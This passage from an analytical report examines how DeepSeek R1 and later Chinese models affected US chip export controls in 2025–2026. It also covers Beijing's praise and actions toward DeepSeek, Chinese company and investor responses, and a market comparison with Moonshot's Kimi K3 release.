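- Exports could not delay any order from an American customer.
- China's total could not exceed half the number of that chip shipped for use in the United States, so China could receive at most a third of the two countries' combined supply.
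- An independent laboratory had to test the chips in the United States before export.
- The buyer had to screen anyone using the chips remotely.

The preamble presents the change as a way to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI, and mentions neither DeepSeek nor a payment to the government. Some of the conditions limit risk, but the cap is less strict than it looks, because it rises with domestic purchases and American customers had been buying H200s since 2024. BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad, so a Chinese company could apply to put H200s in Shanghai on better terms than in Malaysia.

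Trade talks again seem more important than R1. Trump and Xi had agreed a truce at the end of October, in which China paused new restrictions on rare earths and the US paused a rule extending its export restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the US pause into effect through its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). The pause is direct evidence that the administration was willing to bargain with export controls that autumn. It doesn't prove that the H200 was part of the bargain, and Huang had lobbied for access to China throughout the year.

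Security-minded legislators were still citing DeepSeek, but the House letter about Nvidia's engineering help to the company reached Lutnick thirteen days after the H200 rule took effect and had no visible influence on the rule.

### November 2026: renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, so a developer in Beijing could train a model on a server in Malaysia without the chip entering China. Renting remained legal after 31 May 2026, when BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a licence to buy advanced chips. BIS issued the confirmation because its decision not to enforce the diffusion rule had confused exporters, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

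The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricted the renting of advanced chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send these chips to any data centre they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s score about the same each and would total 2.7 times the limit.

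The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for chips to be diverted. American companies are exempt if the required reports are filed. This exemption protects the American cloud business, even though the rule is aimed at China. Another exemption covers the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, which BIS says don't pose the same threat.

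The rule's stated reasons are about security, including weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage, and its summary doesn't name a Chinese model. R1 would be an odd reason for the rule, since the known problem in its case was chips that DeepSeek had bought, which a limit on renting abroad would not have affected. A later model is a better candidate. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) links an official review of rentals that August to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in July.

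A scandal at Nvidia was probably the immediate trigger for the rule. Huang resigned the week before it, after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspected of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Reports also connected her to Chinese intelligence, which Huang disputes. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, recounts reports that Commerce had paused an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

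But a rule this complicated could not have been written in a week. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described it as overdue before its release, and the review in August had already covered the same loophole. The scandal better explains why the rule came out when it did and who controlled it. The announcement by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. (The administration calls AI "super intelligence".) In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. This suggests that officials outside Commerce had taken over a decision that Commerce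 had been slow to make.

Trade talks can't explain the rule, because it came out days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, when a concession would have been more convenient. Domestic politics might explain it, because Democrats had just won control of Congress in the midterm elections and the administration could expect hostile questions about chips reaching China. Some of the officials involved may have wanted to stop the rentals, while others may have wanted to be seen taking action.

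There was also more evidence of smuggling than in early 2025. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that China has received enough restricted Nvidia chips to need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Their public evidence is that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending there. Much of that gap arises because China counts goods by where they were made, while Taiwan counts them by where it shipped them. The figures also include ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. The average price of servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade is more suspicious, at roughly $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than most ordinary servers cost. All three work for SemiAnalysis, which sells supply-chain data, and most of the support for their 1.5-gigawatt estimate is behind its paywall.

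Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). The same day, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its trade blacklist. The rule was still in place in early December, and Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four countries in the region. Huang evidently kept his access to Trump through the scandal, but it's too early to know whether he can use it to loosen the rule, as he did with the H20 restrictions.

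### How much difference the rules could make

On 2 December Rhodium Group published estimates of how looser or tighter export controls would change the American lead in computing power. It measured the lead by dividing the computing power installed in the United States by the total available to Chinese firms, and tested each policy with slow and fast growth in China's own chip production.

| US policy | China's chip production | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 |
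|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | Grows slowly | 7 times | 5 times |
| Looser | Grows quickly | 7 times | 3 times |
| Tighter | Grows slowly | 12 times | 17 times |
| Tighter | Grows quickly | 12 times | 5 times |

The looser policy assumes that Trump makes a deal letting Chinese companies rent computing from the big American cloud providers. The tighter one assumes that the US withdraws the H200 licences and effectively stops both smuggling and unlicensed rentals, which is a demanding assumption given the past four years. Rhodium Group thinks an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two is more likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and because technology executives' influence in the White House rises and falls.

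If China's chip industry grows slowly whatever the US does, tighter rules raise America's lead in 2030 from 5 times to 17. If it grows quickly whatever the US does, they raise the lead only from 3 times to 5. But if Huang is entirely right that the growth depends on the policy, production grows quickly under tight rules and slowly under loose ones, and the lead in 2030 is 5 times in both cases. America would then have given up the sales without increasing its 2030 lead, although its lead in 2027 would still have been larger.

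Other forecasts suggest slow near-term growth. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that Huawei would produce computing power equal to about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027, even if it made chips much faster than most analysts expected. The Institute for Progress estimated that the US would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China if it banned all chip exports in 2026. This figure differs greatly from Rhodium Group's, mainly because the institute assumed no smuggling and appears to have counted only newly acquired chips rather than all installed chips.

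By then the debate over controls had also moved on from R1, and it no longer depended on how DeepSeek trained a model in 2024. Anthropic and others who want tight rules now emphasise recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and argue that a lead in computing power could quickly become decisive. Huang considers such self-improvement a normal step in AI's development.

The table shows which side prevailed in each decision and, separately, R1's likely contribution, which is usually a smaller matter.

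| Decision | What prevailed | Confidence | R1's likely part |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025: licence for the H20 | Security channel, possibly mixed with trade-war pressure | Moderate | Made an older proposal more urgent |
| May 2025: diffusion rule dropped | Commercial interests and allies' complaints | High | A talking point at most |
| July–August 2025: H20 sales resume for a 15% share | Trade bargaining and Nvidia's lobbying | High that security concerns lost; moderate on which of the two mattered more | Little |
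| December 2025–January 2026: H200 sales allowed | Commercial interests, probably helped by the trade truce | High on the direction; moderate on the truce | None visible |
| November 2026: limits on renting chips abroad | Security concerns, with the Nvidia scandal affecting the timing | High on the direction; moderate on the motive | Indirect at most; Kimi K3 is a closer cause |

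## Reading Beijing's praise and what followed it

Liang Wenfeng spoke at a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the afternoon of 20 January 2025, a few hours after DeepSeek released R1 and a week before Nvidia's shares fell. On 17 February he was in the audience when President Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs. These meetings could mean that the state directed R1, that it noticed DeepSeek early, or that it embraced a company that had already succeeded.

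### The two meetings

Some official accounts confirm that Liang attended the first meeting. *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025), the English report by the state news agency Xinhua, names none of the guests. The Chinese television report lists nine speakers, including Liang, according to a translation by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. A week later, *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek* (Zhao Chenchen, 2025), a profile for the state broadcaster CGTN, included a picture of him speaking.

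Geopolitechs puts R1's release at around noon that day. The premier's staff must have invited Liang before then, so they can't have been reacting to R1's popularity or to the fall in Nvidia's shares. They may have noticed V3, which came out in December, or the price war that an earlier DeepSeek model set off among Chinese AI companies in May 2024.

The invitation was partly routine, since Li Qiang holds this meeting every January to discuss a draft of the Government Work Report, his annual policy speech to the legislature. The other speakers included an Olympic gymnast, a hospital's deputy director and a librarian. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* notes that Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, had attended a similar meeting the year before. Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, attended in January 2026, according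 to Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier*, though he is second only if Baidu doesn't count as an AI model company. The premier's staff seem to want someone from AI each year. In 2025 they chose DeepSeek over much larger companies, which ChinaTalk reasonably reads as political recognition.

By the second meeting, R1 was famous enough to explain Liang's invitation. Xinhua's short official account, *Xi attends symposium on private enterprises, delivers speech* (2025), again names no entrepreneurs. But Guo's *Who are the tech giants attending symposium with President Xi?* (2025) identifies Liang in state television footage, and The Standard's *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi* cites a state media account's post that named him.

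Liang did not speak this time. The six speakers included the heads of Huawei, the carmaker BYD and an animal-feed company. Much of the press attention went to Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who had largely disappeared from public view in late 2020 after criticising regulators (Caixin, *President Xi Meets With Jack Ma and Other Tycoons*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reports that analysts saw the meeting as a symbolic end to the government's crackdown on technology companies. RIETI, a Japanese research institute, argues that Liang's attendance showed AI had become a core part of China's national strategy. That may be true, but his attendance is weak evidence for it because the audience was drawn from the whole private sector.

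### Did the state plan the release?

The case for state direction relies heavily on the first meeting. In *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing*, an investigation for the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, Yam and Ha (2025) suggested that government ties could explain how a start-up with 1 million yuan (about $138,000) in 2023 became a global challenger so quickly. But DeepSeek had already finished R1 when Liang met the premier. The 1 million yuan also understates its resources, because High-Flyer was paying for the work and had bought thousands of Nvidia chips.

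Atalan also suspects, in his CSIS article, that Beijing coordinated R1 with three other Chinese releases. Moonshot AI released its Kimi k1.5 reasoning model on the same day as R1, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a new model two days later. R1 also came out on the day of Trump's inauguration, which would suit a government that wanted to send Washington a message.

Competition before the New Year holiday explains the cluster at least as well. OpenAI had previewed o1 in September 2024, which gave every Chinese laboratory the same target at the same time, and DeepSeek had shown an early version of its reasoning model in November. Geopolitechs predicted at the time that one or two more Chinese teams would soon have an equivalent of o1, simply because a company without one would fall behind.

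The publicity also looks unplanned, though this doesn't rule out quiet coordination. A government that had arranged four releases to impress foreigners would probably have told its English-language media to promote them. But Xinhua's English report on Liang's meeting with the premier left him out, and CGTN published its profile a week later, when DeepSeek's app was already at the top of the American charts. The release of R1 and Kimi k1.5 on the same day also suggests a lack of planning, because R1 got nearly all the attention.

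The evidence best fits the view that the Chinese state noticed DeepSeek early and treated it as much more important after R1 succeeded abroad. Liang might still have timed R1's release to have something to show the premier. In that case, the meeting would have affected the release date but not what DeepSeek built.

### How the praise changed

Early praise was about catching up with America. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations quoted the state newspaper China Daily, which called a Chinese model surpassing ChatGPT "a historic moment". He added that Chinese technology executives had praised DeepSeek for innovating despite US export controls, but that nobody in China thought the competition was over. CGTN's profile quoted Liang's old interviews on a similar theme, including his remark that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever.

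In early February China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, turned this into an argument against American policy, telling reporters that the panic over DeepSeek proved technological restrictions don't work. Nvidia made a similar argument in Washington. Like Nvidia, Beijing had an interest in the argument, because it wanted the restrictions lifted.

By the legislature's annual meeting in March, officials were emphasising openness. The legislature's spokesman, Lou Qinjian, presented DeepSeek's free release of its models as a Chinese contribution to the world. The next day Li Qiang delivered the finished *Report on the Work of the Government* (2025), which promised wider use of large AI models. The report continued "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through the economy that he had announced in March 2024. R1 can't have caused that programme, though it gave officials a popular Chinese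 product to use in it.

In April Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership group, and called for self-reliance and for putting AI to practical use. A notice from the Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) shows how such messages reach universities. Its May study guide made the session compulsory reading for staff and students, and all three optional essays were about AI.

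By July 2026, the openness theme had developed into a whole philosophy. *Beyond Sputnik* (2026), an online essay published that month by People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, rejects the comparison with Sputnik because the Soviet satellite started a military race in which each side kept its technology to itself. It claims that the "DeepSeek Moment" grew out of thousands of years of Chinese thought about harmony and shared benefit, and that its purpose was to provide public goods rather than to outcompete rivals.

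The essay's account is a poor guide to why DeepSeek released R1. In the interviews CGTN translated, Liang talked about curiosity, hard problems and the need for China to do original work. The essay relies on statements Xi made in 2022 and 2023, before R1, so it seems to fit DeepSeek into an existing foreign-policy message. It also says that Chinese innovation isn't about military rivalry, but lists hypersonic systems, which are mostly weapons, among China's recent breakthroughs.

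The change of message makes political sense. "We have caught up" appeals to people in China but also helps Americans argue for tighter controls. "We share our technology with everyone" is more useful for winning over countries that might otherwise buy American AI.

### What the state did

The state's actions are better evidence of its aims than its praise is, but some of those actions are much better documented publicly than others.

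| What happened | Evidence that it happened | R1's likely part |
|---|---|---|
| Local governments and state companies adopted DeepSeek | Strong: their own announcements | Large |
| Military units sought DeepSeek-based systems | Strong for tenders, weak for use in combat | Large |
| DeepSeek staff faced travel limits | Moderate: anonymous sources | Large, if the reports are right |
| Officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei chips | Moderate: anonymous sources | Moderate, as the policy was older |
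| State-backed investors bought shares in DeepSeek | Strong: company records | Indirect |
| Ministries proposed export controls on AI | Certain: a published draft | Small |

Chinese state companies and public bodies adopted DeepSeek's models very quickly. In early February 2025 the industry ministry announced that the country's three big state telecoms companies had connected the models to their services. Later that month the Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 "digital employees" built on DeepSeek to help with paperwork. Courts, hospitals and police forces announced similar projects. Central ministries publish less about the software they use, so most of the evidence comes from lower levels of government.

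Those announcements don't show how useful the systems were, since an official could have installed a free model and publicised it that spring just to look modern. In October 2025 the internet regulator and the state planning commission told local governments to share AI systems instead of each building their own, which suggests that some of the rush had been wasteful.

The Chinese military's interest in DeepSeek is also well documented. In October 2025 Reuters reported that a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that year had mentioned DeepSeek, while only one had mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. It also described a vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that used DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support tasks on its own. A tender shows only what a unit wanted to buy, and a manufacturer may exaggerate in its brochure, so neither proves that soldiers rely on DeepSeek.

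Military use of R1 does not prove that DeepSeek cooperated. Anyone, including an army, can download the model without asking the company, just as Microsoft could host it without asking. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services, but the US government has not published evidence that the support was willing.

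The reported limits on DeepSeek's staff are harder to check. In March 2025 The Information reported that some employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that High-Flyer was holding their passports. Two weeks earlier, The Wall Street Journal had reported that the authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Both stories relied on unnamed sources. They are consistent with each other, but High-Flyer could have had its own reasons for restricting travel, such as protecting valuable secrets by keeping its engineers away from foreign recruiters.

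ChinaTalk had warned of something like this in January, writing that official attention brings burdens as well as contracts. If the reports are right, R1 is very likely the reason, since foreign governments had little interest in DeepSeek's staff before R1.

Pressure over chips is the most informative case, because DeepSeek had something to lose by doing what officials wanted. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that after R1's release, officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. The attempt reportedly failed for technical reasons, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips only to run the finished model. These problems delayed the model's release.

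The story again depends on unnamed sources, but it fits what officials were doing in public. That summer the internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, just after Washington had agreed to let the chip back into China. Beijing's policy of replacing foreign chips was years older than R1. R1 made DeepSeek a more valuable example for Huawei, because a famous model trained on Ascend chips would have advertised them very well.

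The state also acquired a small financial interest in DeepSeek. The company took its first outside funding in June 2026, in a round that Liang led himself and that secured his control, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). By November, a second round had raised nearly $16 billion, some of it from powerful state-backed institutions, as The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports.

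According to company records reported in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, the second round's investors together hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a joint company. China Mobile, a state telecoms company, supplied about 7.7% of the money, so its indirect stake is roughly 7.7% of 17.3%, or 1.3%. Tencent, a private company, supplied 9.6%, which gives it about 1.7% on top of what it bought in the first round. The House Select Committee in Washington had linked DeepSeek to China Mobile in April 2025, mainly through code on a login page, and by November 2026 China Mobile owned part of DeepSeek.

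China Mobile's 1.3% stake gives it few votes but may still bring influence. ChinaTalk had warned that DeepSeek might have to accept a "golden share", a small state holding, often about 1%, that comes with special powers such as a board seat. The published records do not show that China Mobile or any other state investor received such powers.

### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the catalogue of those that Chinese companies may not export or need a licence to export. The headline of Chan (2026), *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, slightly overstates this, because the list was a draft open for comment. The ministries did, however, immediately begin requiring exporters of these technologies to register beforehand, as a temporary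 measure.

Some of the proposed bans are plainly about security. They cover AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). They also cover designs for some advanced AI chips.

The treatment of open-weight models matters most for a company like DeepSeek. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a Xinhua interview with a commerce ministry spokesperson, set out how the rules would apply:

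- Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt, so the rules wouldn't affect R1 itself.
- A company releasing restricted technology as open source would get an automatic licence, in most cases as soon as it filed the paperwork.
- Foreign customers could keep using restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces without any licence.
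- Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, though companies using their own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

A release like R1 would therefore remain possible, but DeepSeek might have to tell the government first. An automatic licence is a light burden while it stays automatic, but it creates a point at which officials could refuse a release, which they did not have in January 2025. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, similarly argues that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply of open models but is making clear that it can.

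The spokesperson said the AI controls were meant to prevent misuse and encourage open cooperation, and described the revision as routine work that targets no country. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* repeats this description, while AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) calls the proposal part of China's competition with Washington. Both could be right, since the ministries have revised the catalogue many times since 2001, but in 2020 they added recommendation algorithms just as Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok, which gave Beijing a say in the deal.

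R1 is a weak explanation for controls that came 21 months later, and more recent events fit better. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, had complied with the rules on technology exports. In September the ministry threatened countermeasures if the US acted on its accusations about distillation. R1 helped make Chinese models popular abroad, which probably contributed to the controls more gradually, because the government has much more reason to control an export that foreigners depend on.

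### What Chinese companies did

Chinese companies responded to R1 as quickly as American ones, and in some ways more drastically. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max on 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year, and claimed it beat DeepSeek's V3. Even though Tencent had its own models, it added R1 to its chatbot and began testing it in WeChat, its messaging app, within weeks.

Baidu changed course most sharply. Robin Li had argued for years that closed models were better than open ones, but in February 2025 Baidu said it would make its Ernie chatbot free and release its next model openly. On a call with investors that month, Li said DeepSeek had taught the company that opening its best models helps people adopt them. His statement is strong evidence for the same reason as Altman's "credit to r1", and the motive he gave was about customers.

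The price cuts are harder to attribute to R1, because the Chinese price war was already eight months old when R1 came out. Alibaba had announced a cut of up to 85% on one of its models at the end of December. R1 sustained the pressure to cut prices. In March Baidu offered a reasoning model at half R1's price, and by then DeepSeek itself had begun offering off-peak discounts of up to 75%.

Alibaba's investment plan shows how hard it is to separate commercial from political motives. On 24 February it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous decade. The company had good commercial reasons. Customers wanted to run R1 and similar models in its data centres, and its chairman had just confirmed an agreement to supply AI for iPhones in China, which sent its shares up by over 9% to a three-year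 high. But the plan came a week after Xi had welcomed Jack Ma back into public life. After years in political trouble, Alibaba may well have wanted to show its gratitude by investing in something the leadership cared about.

The best evidence on how widely other companies used DeepSeek comes from Zhao, whose study of American share prices also examined China separately. Zhao posted a question about DeepSeek on the two main websites where Chinese investors can question listed companies, and 925 companies answered. About 215 (23.2%) said they had deployed it, and about 292 (31.6%) said they planned to. They mentioned using it for internal management slightly more often than for products or services.

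Those figures are high for a model only months old, but they come from a preliminary draft and probably overstate adoption. Companies with something to announce were more likely to reply, and they were replying publicly to potential investors. "Deployed" could also mean anything from a rebuilt product to a chatbot on the office network. We can't tell from the replies whether managers adopted DeepSeek to save money or to please officials.

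### What Chinese investors did

Zhao also found that companies exposed to generative AI gained even more in China than in the United States. Dongjun Li's *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch* gives a more detailed picture in an event study of 152 AI-related companies listed in mainland China. It compares their returns first with those of the CSI 300, an index of large companies, and then with those of the CSI 1000, which tracks smaller ones.

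The dates are worked out from the trading calendar because mainland exchanges were closed for the New Year holiday from 28 January to 4 February. Day 0 is 20 January.

| Window | All 152 firms | 38 computing firms | 99 application firms | All 152, against smaller companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 0 to 10 (to 11 February) | +5.9% | +15.1% | +4.9% | +1.1% |
| Days 0 to 15 (to 18 February) | +2.6% | +19.2% | −0.5% | +0.8% |
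| Days 0 to 20 (to 25 February) | +3.6% | +28.7% | −1.4% | −4.2% |

The Chinese computing firms, which sell chips, servers and cloud services, stand out because their American counterparts lost so much. Their shares should have fallen too if R1 simply meant that AI needed less hardware. Investors may have expected Chinese companies to need a lot of computing power to run R1, and to buy more of it from local suppliers because of US export controls.

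The overall gain is much less certain. Li says the conclusion holds under a different index, but switching indexes turns a 20-day gain of 3.6% into a loss of 4.2%. Many AI companies are small, so part of their apparent gain may just reflect a good month for small companies.

The statistical tests also make the results look more certain than they are. Li counts each firm once per day, so 152 firms become 1,672 observations over an 11-day window. The t-statistic, which compares a result with the noise around it, is 15.2 for the 5.9% gain. Researchers usually look for a value of about 2 or more. Counting each firm only once lowers the t-statistic to about 4.6, which is still above that threshold. For the 1.1% gain against smaller companies, it falls from 3.0 to 0.9, too low to rule out chance by the usual standard.

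The 20-day averages also look odd. Fifteen firms belong to both groups, so Li left them out of the separate results. For the averages to agree, those 15 would have had to lose about 27% while the other computing firms gained 29%, which is possible but surprising. Li also finds that the sample did badly before R1 and attributes this to fear of being replaced by new technology, though investors could hardly have been reacting to a model they hadn't seen. A more likely cause is that Li estimated normal returns from a period that includes the huge rally in Chinese shares in September 2024, which would make ordinary returns afterwards look like losses.

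R1's effect would be hard to isolate in any study, because the 20-day window also includes Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs and Alibaba's spending plan. Fortune (2025) reports that Chinese shares rose in anticipation of the meeting, so investors were buying partly because they expected better treatment from the government.

### Can the two channels be separated in China?

Commercial motives can explain the companies' responses in the first few weeks without a government order. Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba were competing with DeepSeek before Xi's meeting, and the price war goes back to 2024. Baidu's chief executive also gave a convincing commercial explanation for its change of policy.

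The evidence is much weaker after mid-February. Export controls were a useful test in Washington because Nvidia and security officials wanted opposite things and argued in public. Chinese companies rarely criticise the leadership openly, and reporters learn less about private meetings in Beijing than about dinners at Mar-a-Lago. The lack of a document showing political pressure on Alibaba is therefore even weaker evidence that there was none than it would be for an American company.

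The most useful cases are those in which a company's interests conflict with the state's wishes. DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia chips, putting its technical and commercial needs first. The travel limits may be another such case, in which the state got its way. The October 2026 proposal is a compromise. Officials asked for more control over models leaving the country but exempted the apps and online services that earn Chinese companies money abroad.

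In many other cases the state has several roles at once. China Mobile, for example, is state-owned, sells access to DeepSeek's models and owns part of DeepSeek. Company records would show the same share purchase whether China Mobile expected a profit, wanted a closer relationship with a supplier, or bought because officials wanted a state company among the owners.

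## Comparing the Kimi K3 release of July 2026

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, eighteen months after R1. Like R1, it performed almost as well as the best American models, and Moonshot promised to let anyone download the weights from 27 July. But K3 was not especially cheap, so it helps test why investors sold Nvidia in January 2025. If they sold because they thought good AI would need fewer chips, a good model at an ordinary price should have hurt the company much less.

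### An expensive Chinese model

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. It scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Financial News (2026) puts it just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. The prices and speeds below come from Taboga.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the whole index | Tokens per second |
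|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | $5,631 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu, China) | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |

K3's output price was half of GPT-5.6 Sol's, whereas R1's had been 96% below o1-preview's. Running the index with K3 cost only 29% less than with Sol, because K3 generated about twice as many tokens as the median model. Moonshot also did not claim that K3 was unusually cheap to train. The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment* (2026) reports that K3's blended price for input and output, $2.30 per million tokens, was the highest yet for a Chinese model.

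### What investors sold this time

Investors reacted to K3 almost at once but took a week to react to R1. Taboga's figures cover two trading days for K3 and one for R1.

| Share or index | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| US semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
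| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

Nvidia fell nearly twice as far as the chip index after R1 in 2025, but less than the index after K3 in 2026. The β of 2 invented for the earlier event-study example gives Nvidia an abnormal return of −14% for R1 and −1.6% for K3.

The comparison with K3 supports the view that worry about chip demand drove the fall in Nvidia's shares in 2025, because R1 came with a claim that good AI could be very cheap and K3 did not. If a strong Chinese model were enough to cause such a fall, K3 should have hurt the shares more. K3 should also have hurt them more if investors in 2025 had mainly feared tighter export controls, since it gave officials at least as much reason to tighten them.

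A good objection to this is that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had almost doubled in the year to April 2026, so investors had learned that cheap models needn't hurt chip sales. They might have kept their Nvidia shares even if K3 had been as cheap as R1. In that case, the small fall in 2026 shows that investors had changed their minds, and is weaker evidence of what they thought in 2025.

Taboga attributes the Chinese losses to K3 adding another credible supplier of near-frontier models. Zhipu and MiniMax sell little besides models, while Alibaba has many other businesses. This explanation is plausible, but K3 cost over three times as much to run as Zhipu's GLM-5.2, so customers who had picked Zhipu for its price had little reason to switch. Goldman Sachs, quoted in The Standard, pointed to doubts about how long any Chinese company could stay ahead of the others. That fits Zhipu better, because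 GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 arrived. Zhipu's shares also had further to fall, having jumped by as much as 40% less than four weeks earlier.

### What else was moving prices

Chip shares were already falling when Moonshot released K3, according to Fortune (2026). By 21 July the US chip index was more than 20% below its recent peak, and the two days in Taboga's comparison accounted for well under half of that decline. Fighting between the United States and Iran had also flared up again.

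If this bad news pushed Nvidia down, K3's effect was smaller than 4.6%, and the contrast with 2025 is even larger. Fortune reports that Nvidia was down only 1.2% by 2 p.m. on Friday 17 July. Unless the selling accelerated sharply that afternoon, most of the two-day fall came on Thursday, when K3 had been out for a few hours at most.

But it was also earnings season, and good results may have hidden some of the damage. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had just reported a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit, a sign of strong demand, though its shares still fell 7% that Friday.

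The Chinese losses are easier to connect to K3, because neither a war nor a fall in chip shares would easily explain why Zhipu lost over a third of its value while Alibaba lost less than 1%. The identical 1.5% falls in the S&P 500 are probably a coincidence.

### Were the laboratories' new models already due?

A few days after K3, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which went to the top of the Artificial Analysis ranking. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and efficient model, around the same time. Some commentators suspected that American laboratories keep finished models in reserve and release them when a competitor catches up. Taboga notes that the order of releases is consistent with this but that no public evidence confirms it.

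K3 can't have been the reason Anthropic built Opus 5, because training and testing such a model takes months. At most, it brought the release forward. We can check this for o3-mini in January 2025, because OpenAI had publicly promised the model before R1 came out, but there is no similar public schedule for Opus 5. The names are a small hint that Opus 5 was due anyway. Anthropic was already selling Fable 5, so a version 5 of Opus was an obvious next product, just as Gemini 3.6 Flash was an obvious successor to 3.5 Flash.

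Anthropic also had less to respond to than the timing suggests. K3 never took first place from Anthropic, whose Fable 5 stayed ahead throughout. Within days of the release, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them.

### The quarrel in Washington

K3 revived an argument that officials had been having in private since 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relies on anonymous sources, describes four proposals from that year:

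- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, its trade blacklist.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber office considered an advisory about the threat from Chinese laboratories.
- The White House considered an order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
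- Commerce circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open-weight models.

Officials who wanted to avoid regulation killed all four proposals. The public record from 2025 mostly shows limits on government use, but security officials apparently wanted to go much further and lost to colleagues with commercial priorities. The hosting order, for instance, could have made it risky for Microsoft and Amazon to offer R1. Axios doesn't say that R1 prompted the proposals, though R1 had made Chinese models far more popular in America.

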